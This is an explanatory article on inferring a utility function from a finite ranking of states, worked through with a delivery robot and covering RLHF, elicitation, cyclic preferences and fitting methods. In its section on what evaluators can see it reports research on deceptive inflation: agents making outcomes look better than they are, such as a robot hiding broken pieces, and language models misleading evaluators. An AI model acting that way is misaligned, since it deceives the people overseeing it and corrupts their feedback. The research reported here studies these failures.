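# Learning a utility function from a finite human ranking of states

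## What a ranking of states says and what it leaves out

A utility function assigns a number to every state of the world, with higher numbers for preferred states. Economists use utility functions to describe what people want, and computer scientists use them to specify what a machine should pursue. Hardly anyone could write down their own utility function, but most people can rank a handful of states from best to worst. Learning a utility function from a ranking means using the ranking to assign numbers to every state a machine might bring about, including states the person didn't rank.

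AI companies already do something close to this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use people's comparisons of responses to train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses roughly as those people would. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the full method. A ranking of states is simpler than a large collection of such comparisons, which makes the difficulties easier to see.

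### Twelve states, five of them ranked

A state is a description of how things stand, detailed enough for the purpose at hand. The state space is the set of all states that the agent (the machine or program that acts) could bring about or meet, whether or not the human has considered them. Take a delivery robot whose day ends in a state (p, b), where p is the number of parcels delivered, from 0 to 3, and b is the number of objects broken, from 0 to 2. Four possibilities for p and three for b make a state space of 12. The robot's owner ranks five of these states, best first:

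(3,0) ≻ (2,0) ≻ (3,1) ≻ (1,0) ≻ (2,1)

The sign ≻ means "is better than". The five states form the ranked set, which is the finite set of states that the human has put in order. The owner would evidently give up one parcel to save a vase, since two parcels and no damage rank above three parcels and one broken vase, but not two, since three parcels and one broken vase rank above one parcel and no damage.

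Economists build a ranking from comparisons between pairs. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, imagine a questionnaire about every pair of alternatives x and y, with three permitted answers: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I find them equally desirable. Respondents cannot say how strongly they prefer one to the other. The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. The answers form a preference relation if they are complete, meaning that x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both) for every pair, and transitive, meaning that whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z, also x ≽ z.

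People often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein invited readers to fill in a questionnaire with 36 questions about nine holiday packages, and only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses were free of violations. An ordered list like the owner's cannot contain a cycle, so it cannot show whether the owner would have given cyclic answers if asked about each pair separately.

### Numbers for a finite ranking

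Every complete, transitive ranking of a finite set has a utility function, a function u for which u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. To prove this, let u(x) be the number of states ranked strictly below x.

- Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, any state below y is also below x. So x has at least as many states below it as y has, and u(x) ≥ u(y).
- Suppose x ≽ y fails. By completeness, y ≻ x. Every state below x is then below y too, and y has x itself below it in addition. So u(y) is at least u(x) + 1, and u(x) ≥ u(y) fails as well.

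MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* uses nearly the same count, the number of alternatives that x is at least as good as. Osborne and Rubinstein instead assign 1 to the worst alternatives, remove them, assign 2 to the worst of those left, and so on until none remain. They credit Ragnar Frisch (1926) with the formal notion of a preference relation and Herman Wold (1943) with the first analysis of when a utility function can represent one.

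The count works because the set is finite. On an infinite set, a utility function may not exist. The standard counterexample, which Osborne and Rubinstein credit to Gérard Debreu, is a person who ranks the points of a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. No assignment of real numbers reproduces that order. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in two alternatives do not reverse a strict preference between them. If the robot's state also included its exact arrival time, there would be infinitely many states instead of twelve, and its designers would need an assumption of this kind to be sure that a utility function exists.

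For the robot, counting gives the numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but infinitely many other choices represent the ranking equally well. If f is any strictly increasing function, then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so applying f to the numbers preserves the ranking. Conversely, any two utility functions for the same ranking differ only by a strictly increasing transformation, because both must order the states the same way, including ties. Here are two utility functions that fit the owner's list.

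| State | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 4 | 10 |
| (2,0) | 3 | 9 |
| (3,1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2,1) | 0 | 0 |

If we read the columns as strengths of preference, they describe two quite different owners who would give the robot the same ranking. The owner in column u considers every step down the list equally bad. The owner in column v considers two parcels and no damage nearly as good as a perfect day, and everything below that disastrous to varying degrees.

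The list carries only ordinal information. It shows which of two states is better, but not how much better. Cardinal information makes differences between utilities comparable, so it fixes utility up to a zero point and unit. Temperature works this way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but on both scales the step from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C. Likewise, the only changes that preserve the cardinal meaning of a utility u are those from u to au + b, with a positive. The columns above differ by more than such a change, because the drop from (2,0) to (3,1) is as large as the drop from (3,0) to (2,0) in column u and seven times as large in column v.

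### The reconstruction problem

The reconstruction problem is to recover a utility function over the whole state space from a ranking of finitely many states. The learner must infer the missing strengths of preference among the ranked states and work out where the unranked states belong.

The ranking would be enough if the robot could always foresee exactly how its day would end and could reach only the five ranked states. It would pick the highest-ranked state available. When outcomes are uncertain, the robot also needs to know how strongly one state is preferred to another. Suppose it has delivered two parcels, and the third address is up a narrow staircase lined with flowerpots. If it turns back, the day ends in (2,0). If it climbs, there is a 60% chance that it delivers the parcel without breaking anything, (3,0), and a 40% chance that it delivers the parcel and smashes a pot, (3,1).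 The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

With column u, climbing is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, and turning back is worth 3. The robot climbs. With column v, climbing is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 against 9, and the robot goes home. The chance of success at which the robot should be indifferent is

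[u(2,0) − u(3,1)] / [u(3,0) − u(3,1)],

which comes to 50% for column u and 87.5% for column v. Other numbers that fit the list give any value strictly between 0 and 100%. On the question of how much risk to take on the stairs, then, the owner's ranking is no guide whatever. A change of zero point or unit leaves the fraction alone, and this is why cardinal information is enough for decisions under risk.

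The same problem arises whenever an improvement in one place must be weighed against a loss in another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two language models on three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous piece of medical advice on one prompt, and the second does slightly better on the other two. A count of wins favours the second model by two to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, the first model is ahead by 100 to 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. This is a worst-case result, so an ordinal method may well choose correctly for many preferences, but it is impossible to tell from its data which choices are correct.

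Their proof uses a single preference, the developer's, so disagreement between people does not cause the problem. Adding people does not remove it either, because according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), populations whose preferences differ fundamentally in terms of welfare can produce identical comparison data. Strength of preference can be measured, but only by asking the human for more than a ranking.

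### States nobody ranked

The list leaves out seven of the robot's twelve states: (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (3,2). This causes a problem even when every outcome is certain. Suppose a wheel sticks one morning. The robot can stay in its dock and end the day in (0,0), or it can go out and, because of the wheel, certainly end in (2,1). The owner never said whether a day of doing nothing is better or worse than two parcels and a broken vase. Knowing the exact strengths of the owner's preferences among the five ranked states would not settle this choice, just as a complete ranking of all twelve states would not have settled the one on the staircase.

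The owner's list leaves a lot open, even in a world this small. Twelve states make 66 pairs, and the list settles 10 of them. Leaving ties aside, 3,991,680 orderings of all twelve states agree with the list. Some are implausible, such as those that put (3,2) at the top, and most people would reject these by assuming that breaking more things is worse. That assumption about the owner is sensible, but it did not come from the list, and it does not settle the choice between (0,0) and (2,1).

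An agent that compares a ranked state with an unranked one has to place the unranked one somewhere. If unranked states default to zero, their place depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the ranked states. In column u, this default puts (0,2), a day with no parcels and two breakages, level with (2,1). The column would represent the ranking just as well with 5 subtracted from every number, but the same default would then make (0,2) better than a perfect day.

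When states are described in more detail, a ranking covers a much smaller share of them. Ten features with four levels each give about a million states, so a human who ranked a hundred of them would have covered roughly one in ten thousand. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) treats it as normal for the observed preferences to be a negligible fraction of the possible ones, which makes generalising beyond them essential. There are theorems about recovering a utility function from finite data, but they depend on what one assumes about its shape.

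De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general form of this difficulty the value generalization problem. For example, he would much rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show it. A machine could be right about every value he has communicated and still be wrong about the scorpion. He thinks the problem is soluble because people value many things as means to others, so a machine that knows he values his health could infer that he doesn't want the scorpion there. But he also observes that the problem grows with the agent's powers. A program that picks the next song needs to know only its user's opinion of songs, while one that can affect almost anything needs to know its user's preferences about almost anything, including unprecedented catastrophes.

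Designers also can't count on the agent to stay near the states they had in mind. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, was meant to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks of its own circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. This solution had not occurred to the designers, so they had no reason to rate it beforehand. Soares concludes that training data may cover every relevant dimension its makers can think of and still miss one that matters. The pair (p, b) also leaves out something that matters, since a robot that delivers three parcels and parks across a fire exit also ends its day in (3,0).

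### Ambitious value learning

Soares asked in 2015 how a system could learn what to value from labelled examples of outcomes, because he thought that writing the goal by hand was difficult if not impossible. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a project of this sort, in which an AI system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The project is ambitious because it aims to go beyond imitating people, which can at best match what they do. A system that pursues what people care about might serve them better than they could serve themselves.

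The post is about whether this could work in principle, so it assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories of their life so far. These assumptions remove some practical worries, such as acting on the utility function before the learning has settled, or meeting situations unlike those in the data. Both worries apply in full to the robot, which has only a finite ranking of five states.

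The robot's task is easier in one respect because the owner has stated what they want, so the robot need not infer it from their behavior. But the discussion under the post raises a problem with relying on such statements. A learner meant to outperform people needs a model of their mistakes, and taking their word on something means assuming they are not mistaken about it. A robot that treats the list as correct therefore assumes that the owner is not mistaken about any of the five states.

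Some critics doubt that there is a utility function to learn, because people's choices so often contradict each other. One reply in the same discussion is that an ordering over possible courses of action would be enough, since one could take the best of them and find a utility function that makes it optimal. Another participant objected that much of that ordering would consist of difficult judgement calls, and that we have no standard we can properly describe for telling when we have made one badly. Five endings to a robot's day are easier to judge than whole courses of action, but the owner may still have hesitated for some time between (3,1) and (1,0), and a bare list doesn't record that.

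## Collecting the ranking

The robot's owner can easily rank five states by hand. With a thousand states, the designer has to decide what to ask the owner and how often. That decision affects which errors end up in the ranking and whether anyone notices them.

### Ranking, comparing or picking the best

A designer can ask a person to rank all the states at once, pick the better of two, or pick the best of several. Few people could rank a thousand descriptions in one sitting, so the designer usually has to build a long ranking from the answers to many smaller questions.

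Asking about every pair of n states takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 499,500 for 1,000 states. At ten seconds a question, that's almost 1,400 hours. Most of this work is unnecessary if the answers are transitive, because someone who prefers x to y and y to z doesn't need to compare x with z. A sorting procedure can therefore keep an ordered list and insert one new state at a time, comparing it with the middle state, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Each answer halves the number of places where the new state could go, so ten questions are enough to place even the thousandth. The whole ranking takes fewer than 10,000 questions, or about 25 hours.

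No method can do much better in the worst case. There are 1,000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 × ... × 1), and q pairwise comparisons can distinguish at most 2^q of them, so q must be at least log₂(1,000!), which is about 8,529.

| States | All pairs | Sorting by insertion, at most | No method can guarantee fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 66 | 33 | 29 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 525 |
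| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 | 8,530 |

Sorting takes few questions because it never checks an answer. If the owner answers the first question about a new state wrongly, the state goes into the wrong half of the list, and no later question about it can correct this. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, nearly one in ten of the states that need ten questions will end up in the wrong place. Many of these errors will be small, since people mostly confuse states that they consider about equally good. A more serious drawback is that sorting skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so it can never reveal a cycle in the owner's preferences. An owner with cyclic preferences would still get a consistent ranking, but it would depend on which questions were asked. To detect a cycle, the designer has to ask some questions that look redundant.

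People also answer the same question differently on different days, so one pass through the states may not be enough. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) calculated how many passes a learner needs. In their model, every item has a fixed utility, but a new random error shifts it each time the person looks at the items. The errors are independent draws from a single log-concave distribution, such as the normal or logistic, with variance at most V. The learner sees either the order of all the shifted utilities (full-ranking feedback) or only which item came top (winner-only feedback). With high probability, it must produce a ranking that misorders only pairs of items whose true utilities differ by less than a tolerance ε.

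Full rankings require about V/ε² passes, where ε is the tolerance. Winners alone require about V/(P_min ε²), where P_min is the least likely winner's probability of coming top. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of passes in both cases. Alovisetti and colleagues give an algorithm for each kind of feedback and prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on either figure by more than logarithmic factors.

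P_min can be tiny. If the owner's five states have utilities 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the errors follow a Gumbel distribution of scale 1, a state's chance of winning is proportional to e^u. The bottom state, (2,1), then wins about once in 86 passes, so the winner-only figure is about 86 times the full-ranking one. To learn whether (1,0) is better than (2,1), the learner has to wait until one of them beats three better states by chance. A perfectly consistent owner would pick (3,0) every time and reveal nothing about how the other four compare.

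The obvious remedy is to remove the winner after each pick and ask again, which gives a full ranking of five states after four picks. Alovisetti and colleagues keep every item in every round and leave smaller selections for later work. They count a full ranking and a single pick as one interaction each, though a full ranking takes a person longer. A factor of 86 easily outweighs the extra effort for five states, but nobody will rank a thousand states in one sitting, so the comparison has little practical meaning at that size.

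Saha and Gopalan (2019) had claimed that winner-only feedback needs far fewer rounds, about n/ε² for n items. Alovisetti and colleagues trace the disagreement to the definition of a mistake. Saha and Gopalan measured errors in e^u, so confusing two very bad items added little to the error. That may be good enough for a robot that can nearly always reach a good ending, but not for one that must sometimes choose between two bad ones.

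### Ranking a state for what it leads to

Even a ranking with no mistakes can mislead if the person ranks states by one criterion and the learner assumes another. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In reinforcement learning, a state's reward is what the state is worth in itself, and its value also includes the rewards expected to follow.

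Suppose the robot's designer asks the owner to rank moments during the day. The robot waits in its depot. Each minute, there is a 1% chance that it takes a parcel to the customer's gate, where it blocks the pavement. It can stay there, or hand over the parcel in the next minute and then return to the depot to wait again. Marklund and colleagues analyse the same example, apart from the delivery setting and the exact numbers.

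| State | Reward per minute | Value, compared with the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Standing at the gate | −1 | 18.6 |
| Handing over the parcel | 20 | 19.8 |

A full round takes 102 minutes on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a minute. The gate has a high value because a robot already there has avoided an average wait of 100 minutes.

An owner who ranks the three states by reward puts the gate last, while one who ranks them by value puts it second, just behind the delivery. Both are reasonable answers to the question "Which state is better?" Suppose the learner treats a ranking by value as a ranking by reward, and estimates the other two rewards correctly but gives the gate +1. By these estimates, a full round earns 21 in 102 minutes, about 0.21 a minute, whereas standing at the gate earns 1 a minute. The robot therefore stands at the gate all day,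 and its true average reward is −1 a minute, the lowest any behaviour could achieve.

Marklund and colleagues define a learned reward function as conflating reward and value if, apart from its zero point and unit, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

with β above 0 and at most 1. In the robot's case, a β of just over 6% is enough to keep it at the gate. They prove that, however small a degree of conflation one fixes in advance, the same thing happens once the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the depot small enough.

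More data does not necessarily help if the learner makes the wrong assumption about how people compare behaviour. Reward learning methods commonly assume that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Marklund and colleagues consider people who also take into account the value of the state where each stretch ends. If these people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data a learner that makes the common assumption learns the value function, up to a constant, and uses it as the reward.

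Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition to be too strict for real settings. They identify an environment as dangerous when the states with high reward are hard to revisit and some state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in. The video game Montezuma's Revenge is an example, because the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and completing the level ends the game. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

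The owner's original list is safer because it describes how days end, and reward and value would be the same if nothing followed. But other days do follow, so the ranking can still reflect later consequences. For example, the owner may rank (2,0) above (3,1) only because a broken vase means a higher insurance premium. A robot that took this for a dislike of broken vases would keep giving up parcels to save vases even after the owner found a better insurer.

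### Regret, and who knows the best move

If people judge behaviour partly by where it leads, the learner could build this into its model of their answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed doing so with regret, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

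regret = value of the first state − (rewards along the way + value of the last state),

where both values assume the best possible behaviour from that state onwards. The model makes the probability of preferring one stretch to another a logistic function of the difference in regret, so that lower regret makes a choice more likely.

One example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so the rewards in the clip add up to zero. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped, so the rewards add up to less than zero. Comparing the clips by total reward therefore favours the first, while comparing them by regret favours the second, which most people would presumably prefer.

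To test the model, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50, with smaller gains and losses along the way. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had evidently not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error on answers it hadn't been fitted to. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50–50 scores 0.69. The model that adds up rewards scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. This is a modest improvement, since the models typically gave the person's actual answer probabilities of 54% and 57%, respectively. With plenty of data, reward functions learned under either model led to near-optimal driving. With little data, those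 learned under the regret model did so more often.

Regret is also relevant to the staircase problem. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, but someone who compares outcomes ranks the prize first, safety second and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11. Someone who judges decisions by regret prefers the gamble when it was the right choice, even in a clip where it lost, so their answers show whether the risk was worth taking. To rank by regret, the owner would judge the robot's decision to climb the stairs and ignore, as far as possible, whether a flowerpot broke.

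That requires the owner to know what the best decision was, which is a lot to ask. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot searches a grid for treasure. One person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it heads left. A learner that has the correct map and assumes the person has it too will conclude that something desirable is on the left.

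Marklund and Van Roy instead score a stretch of behaviour by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards along the way plus the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of the last state's value. The learner infers both the rewards and the estimates from the person's choices. Under two assumptions about how those choices relate to the person's preferences over whole futures, if the inferred rewards and estimates together reproduce all the choices, the rewards rank whole futures as the person would.

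Under this model, a single state is a stretch of behaviour with no steps, so its score is just the person's estimate of its value. A ranking of single states therefore carries no direct information about rewards. To learn what the owner thinks of the gate itself, the designer could ask them to compare a minute at the gate followed by the depot with a minute in the depot followed by the depot. Both end in the same state, so whatever the owner expects to happen afterwards cancels out.

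Confusing the two quantities isn't always harmful. Marklund and colleagues report that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that an agent still behaves optimally if it treats optimal advantage (regret with the sign reversed) as its reward, provided the learner has the exact advantage of every action. Agents did poorly in tests with learned approximations.

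Designers can also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen model without changing what they wanted. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but this was only a proof of concept because it requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to judge in a particular way also worked well, but in a follow-up where people had to apply the training to a new task, they no longer conformed to one of the models. Rewording the question helped in some settings but not in others. Still, good wording takes almost no effort, and "Which would you rather have, if everything afterwards were the same?" is a better question than "Which is better?"

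### What the person can see

The owner can only rank what they believe happened. Suppose they value each parcel at 2 points and each breakage at −3, which reproduces their list exactly. They judge the robot's day from a porch camera that doesn't show the area behind the hedge. The robot delivers three parcels and breaks a vase behind the hedge, so the day ends in (3,1), worth 3 points. The owner believes the state is (3,0) and gives it 6. A learner that is given the true state and treats the owner's score as accurate will infer that breaking this vase did not lower the owner's utility.

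*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects real cases in which people misjudged what an AI had done. In one from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, so people gave it positive feedback. In a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), language models misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking that the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

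*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens favours behaviour that maximises how good things look to them. This behaviour has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes things look better than they are, as the robot would if it swept the broken pieces behind the hedge. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to make its good behaviour visible, as the robot would if it skipped a delivery to show the camera every unbroken vase.

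Lang and Forré suggest attributing the person's feedback to what that person believed had happened. If the learner knows that the owner saw (3,0), it assigns the 6 points to (3,0) and learns nothing about (3,1). This avoids a false conclusion about (3,1), but it may leave some values unknown. If the owner never notices a breakage, they will score days as (3,0), (2,0) and (1,0), and the learner can't work out from these scores how much a breakage lowers the score. One day on which the owner does see a broken vase is enough to work this out, if they really score each parcel and each breakage separately. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the evaluator believes occurred linearly span all the combinations that can actually occur.

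Their analysis is theoretical. It assumes that the learner knows which features the evaluator cares about and what the evaluator believed on each occasion, and for most of the paper it lets evaluators report exact scores. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest that large AI models could supply approximate models of people's beliefs. With a robot and five states, the designer could simply ask the owner how many parcels and breakages they think each day involved, and record the answers next to the ranking.

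### Answers that go round in a circle

When people answer questions about pairs separately, contradictions are normal, as they were in Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire. Suppose that the robot's owner compares three states two at a time and prefers

- (1,0) to (2,1), because the extra parcel isn't worth a vase;
- (2,1) to (3,2), for the same reason;
- (3,2) to (1,0), because delivering everything now seems more important than two vases.

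No utility function fits these answers. It would need u(1,0) > u(2,1) > u(3,2) > u(1,0), which would make u(1,0) greater than itself.

One repair, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. With one answer for each pair, three rankings tie at one contradiction each, but more answers can break the tie. Suppose the owner considers each pair ten times over several weeks, and prefers (1,0) to (2,1) nine times, (2,1) to (3,2) eight times, and (3,2) to (1,0) six times. The ranking (1,0) ≻ (2,1) ≻ (3,2) contradicts 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 of the 30 answers, and every other ranking contradicts more. Kemeny's method therefore selects this ranking, which overrides the owner's preference for (3,2) over (1,0), the least consistent of the three.

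Finding the ranking is the hard part. A computer can check all 120 orders of five states almost instantly, but the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For a thousand states, designers may have to accept an approximation.

Hodge decomposition takes a different approach and splits the comparisons into a part that comes from a utility function and a part that only goes round in circles. For each pair, take the margin, meaning the number of times the owner chose one state minus the number of times they chose the other. The margins here are 8, 6 and 2. Then find the utilities whose differences come closest to these margins, by least squares. When every pair has the same number of answers, each state's utility is the sum of its margins against the other states, divided by the number of states:

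- u(1,0) = (8 − 2)/3 = 2
- u(2,1) = (6 − 8)/3 ≈ −0.67
- u(3,2) = (2 − 6)/3 ≈ −1.33

Subtracting the differences between these utilities from the margins leaves the same amount, about 5.33, on each step round the circle. The split is unique, and a computer can find it quickly even for large problems. The circular part, which measures the contradiction, makes up 82% of the owner's answers by sums of squares, so these utilities deserve little confidence.

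Both methods put (1,0) first here, but they can disagree. Suppose the owner prefers a to b three times out of five, a to c three times out of five, and b to c every time. Kemeny's method puts a first because a wins both its comparisons. Hodge decomposition puts b first because b's large margin over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. Putting b first means treating a reliable preference as a strong one, which is a substantial assumption about the owner.

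One informal experiment tested whether a neural network could learn a utility function from circular comparisons without any special repair. The experimenter generated comparisons between items on a list and trained the network to give the preferred item in each pair the higher number. The network learned the correct order when the comparisons were consistent, and still did when 10% of the choices were random. When the experimenter put a loop among a few items, the network recovered a reasonable overall order and gave the looped items similar numbers. The experimenter found this promising because items that people cannot reliably tell apart may well be almost equally good, in which case the network would be learning strength of preference without being trained to.

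The squeezing is weaker evidence of near-indifference than it seems. If the only data are three answers that form a loop, giving all three items the same number minimises the training error, whatever the reason for the loop. The network would produce the same numbers for an owner who is nearly indifferent between (1,0), (2,1) and (3,2) as for one who feels strongly each time but attends to something different in each comparison.

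One reader of the experiment pointed out that Hodge decomposition gives an explicit answer without a network. Another asked why the experimenter hadn't stored one number for each item, given how few there were. The experimenter replied that a network can use similarities to score items it has never seen, which a table of numbers cannot do. A further exchange compared the two repairs using the example of someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. Hodge decomposition would treat all three flavours as equally good, while Kemeny's method would reverse one preference. Reversing one keeps more of what the person said, but with only one answer for each pair, the choice of which to reverse is arbitrary.

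One commenter questioned whether a machine should repair the answers at all. Some utility function always fits best, however contradictory the answers are, and the commenter found it worrying to act on one when the contradictions were severe. They suggested that an AI system could point out the inconsistency and ask the person to resolve it. This is easy with three states. The owner might see all three answers side by side and decide that two vases are too many after all. They might also explain that it depends on whose vases they are, which would mean that the description (p, b) leaves out something that matters to them.

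## Fitting numbers to the ranked states

Once the owner is happy with the ranking, the designer has to turn it into numbers. Counting how many states lie below each one would work, but it makes every step equal and gives no number to a state outside the list. Fitting methods instead start from a formula with a few unknowns and look for values that reproduce the ranking. For the robot, the simplest formula is

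u(p, b) = p − w·b,

where a parcel is worth 1 and w is the number of parcels the owner would give up to avoid one breakage. The five ranked states then have utilities 3, 2, 3 − w, 1 and 2 − w, and each step down the list puts a condition on w:

- (3,0) ≻ (2,0) requires 3 > 2, which is always true.
- (2,0) ≻ (3,1) requires 2 > 3 − w, so w > 1.
- (3,1) ≻ (1,0) requires 3 − w > 1, so w < 2.
- (1,0) ≻ (2,1) requires 1 > 2 − w, so again w > 1.

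Every w strictly between 1 and 2 reproduces the list, and no other value does. The list's other six comparisons follow from these four by transitivity, so they don't narrow the range further.

The formula is a strong assumption because it excludes the owners described by u and v, the two earlier columns of numbers, although both would have given the robot exactly this list. For both owners, the third parcel is worth 1 on a day without breakages and 2 on a day with one breakage, and no value of w can produce that. The next section takes up the separate problem of whether the gaps between fitted numbers mean anything.

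### Maximum margin

The designer could choose w between 1 and 2 by making the smallest gap between neighbouring states as large as possible, so that the closest comparisons are harder to reverse. The gaps are 1, w − 1, 2 − w and w − 1. The smallest gap is greatest when w − 1 = 2 − w, which gives w = 1.5.

Maximum-margin fitting applies this idea to any number of features. Let each parcel be worth a and each breakage cost c, so that u = a·p − c·b, and require every state to beat the next by at least 1:

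- a ≥ 1
- c − a ≥ 1
- 2a − c ≥ 1

The next step is to choose the weights that satisfy these conditions and minimize a² + c². The smallest gap is 1, so smaller weights make that gap larger in proportion to them. Adding the second and third conditions gives a ≥ 2, and the second then gives c ≥ 3. Setting a = 2 and c = 3 satisfies all the conditions, so these are the chosen weights. Each parcel adds 2 to the score, each breakage subtracts 3, and w is 3/2 as before. The five states score 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The required gap of 1 was arbitrary, and a gap of 10 would have given weights of 20 and 30.

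Other rules for choosing among the weights can behave less well. Kingston and Egerstedt, in *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders*, wanted robots to imitate people, which requires a measure of how similar a robot's movements are to a person's. To test their method, they had thirteen people look at pairs of photographs from a set of nine apples and judge which apple looked more like an orange. Each apple had 15 measured features, including colour, width and stem length. Kingston and Egerstedt looked for a weighted sum of these features that gave the more orange-like apple in each pair a lower score. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1. Among the weights that fitted, they chose the ones that made the best apple's score as low as possible. The same weights can then be used to score any apple whose features can be measured.

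Ten of the 15 weights came out as zero. The largest were for greenness and width, at about 0.28 each, and Kingston and Egerstedt concluded that greenness mattered most. Nine apples are weak evidence for this conclusion, and the size of a weight also depends on the units of its feature. Their problem is a linear program, meaning that the conditions and the quantity to minimise are linear, and solvers usually return a corner of the permitted region. With 15 unknowns, at least 15 conditions hold exactly at a corner. The sum of the weights accounts for one and the zero weights for ten, so at least four comparisons must have come out as ties, which the conditions allowed. The zeros may therefore come from the solver stopping at a corner, and the people may have considered more than five features.

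They also tried a cost function equal to the distance from an unknown ideal state. Each comparison then restricts the ideal to the preferred state's side of the plane halfway between the two states. For the robot's list, every ideal that fits has more than 2.5 parcels and fewer than −0.5 breakages. For example, an ideal of 2.7 parcels and −0.8 breakages reproduces the ranking perfectly, but the robot can't achieve it because the number of breakages can't be negative.

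### Values that bend

The first parcel may matter more to the owner than the third. Decision analysts have a family of methods called UTA, from the French *utilités additives*, that allows for this. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, describe the original version:

1. Give each feature its own value function. Divide the feature's range into equal intervals and let the value change at a constant rate within each. The unknowns are the values at the breakpoints.
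2. Add the values of the features to get the utility of a state. Improving a feature must never lower its value. The worst level of every feature is worth 0, and the best levels together are worth 1.
3. Require each ranked state to beat the next by at least a small amount ε.
4. Give each ranked state two error terms, one for overestimating its utility and one for underestimating it, and minimise the sum of all the errors.

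This is another linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly. If the total error is zero, some function of this form reproduces the ranking.

For the robot, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the utility gained from the first, second and third parcels, and let y₁ and y₂ be the utility lost from the first and second breakages. The list requires x₃ to be positive and y₁ to be larger than both x₂ and x₃ but smaller than their sum. It places no condition on x₁ or y₂ because the owner ranked no day with zero parcels or two breakages.

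Many functions satisfy these conditions, and Greco and colleagues object that choosing one of them is arbitrary, as is choosing the number of breakpoints. In the robot example, even a reasonable choice can turn out badly. If the designer picks the function with the largest possible ε, x₂ and x₃ are 2/7 each, y₁ is 3/7, and x₁ and y₂ are both zero. The first parcel of the day then adds no value, and a second breakage takes none away. This happens because the total value has to be 1, and ε is largest when all of that value is assigned to the parcels and breakages that distinguish the ranked states. Greco and colleagues propose keeping every function that fits and reporting what holds under all of them, which will matter for the states nobody ranked.

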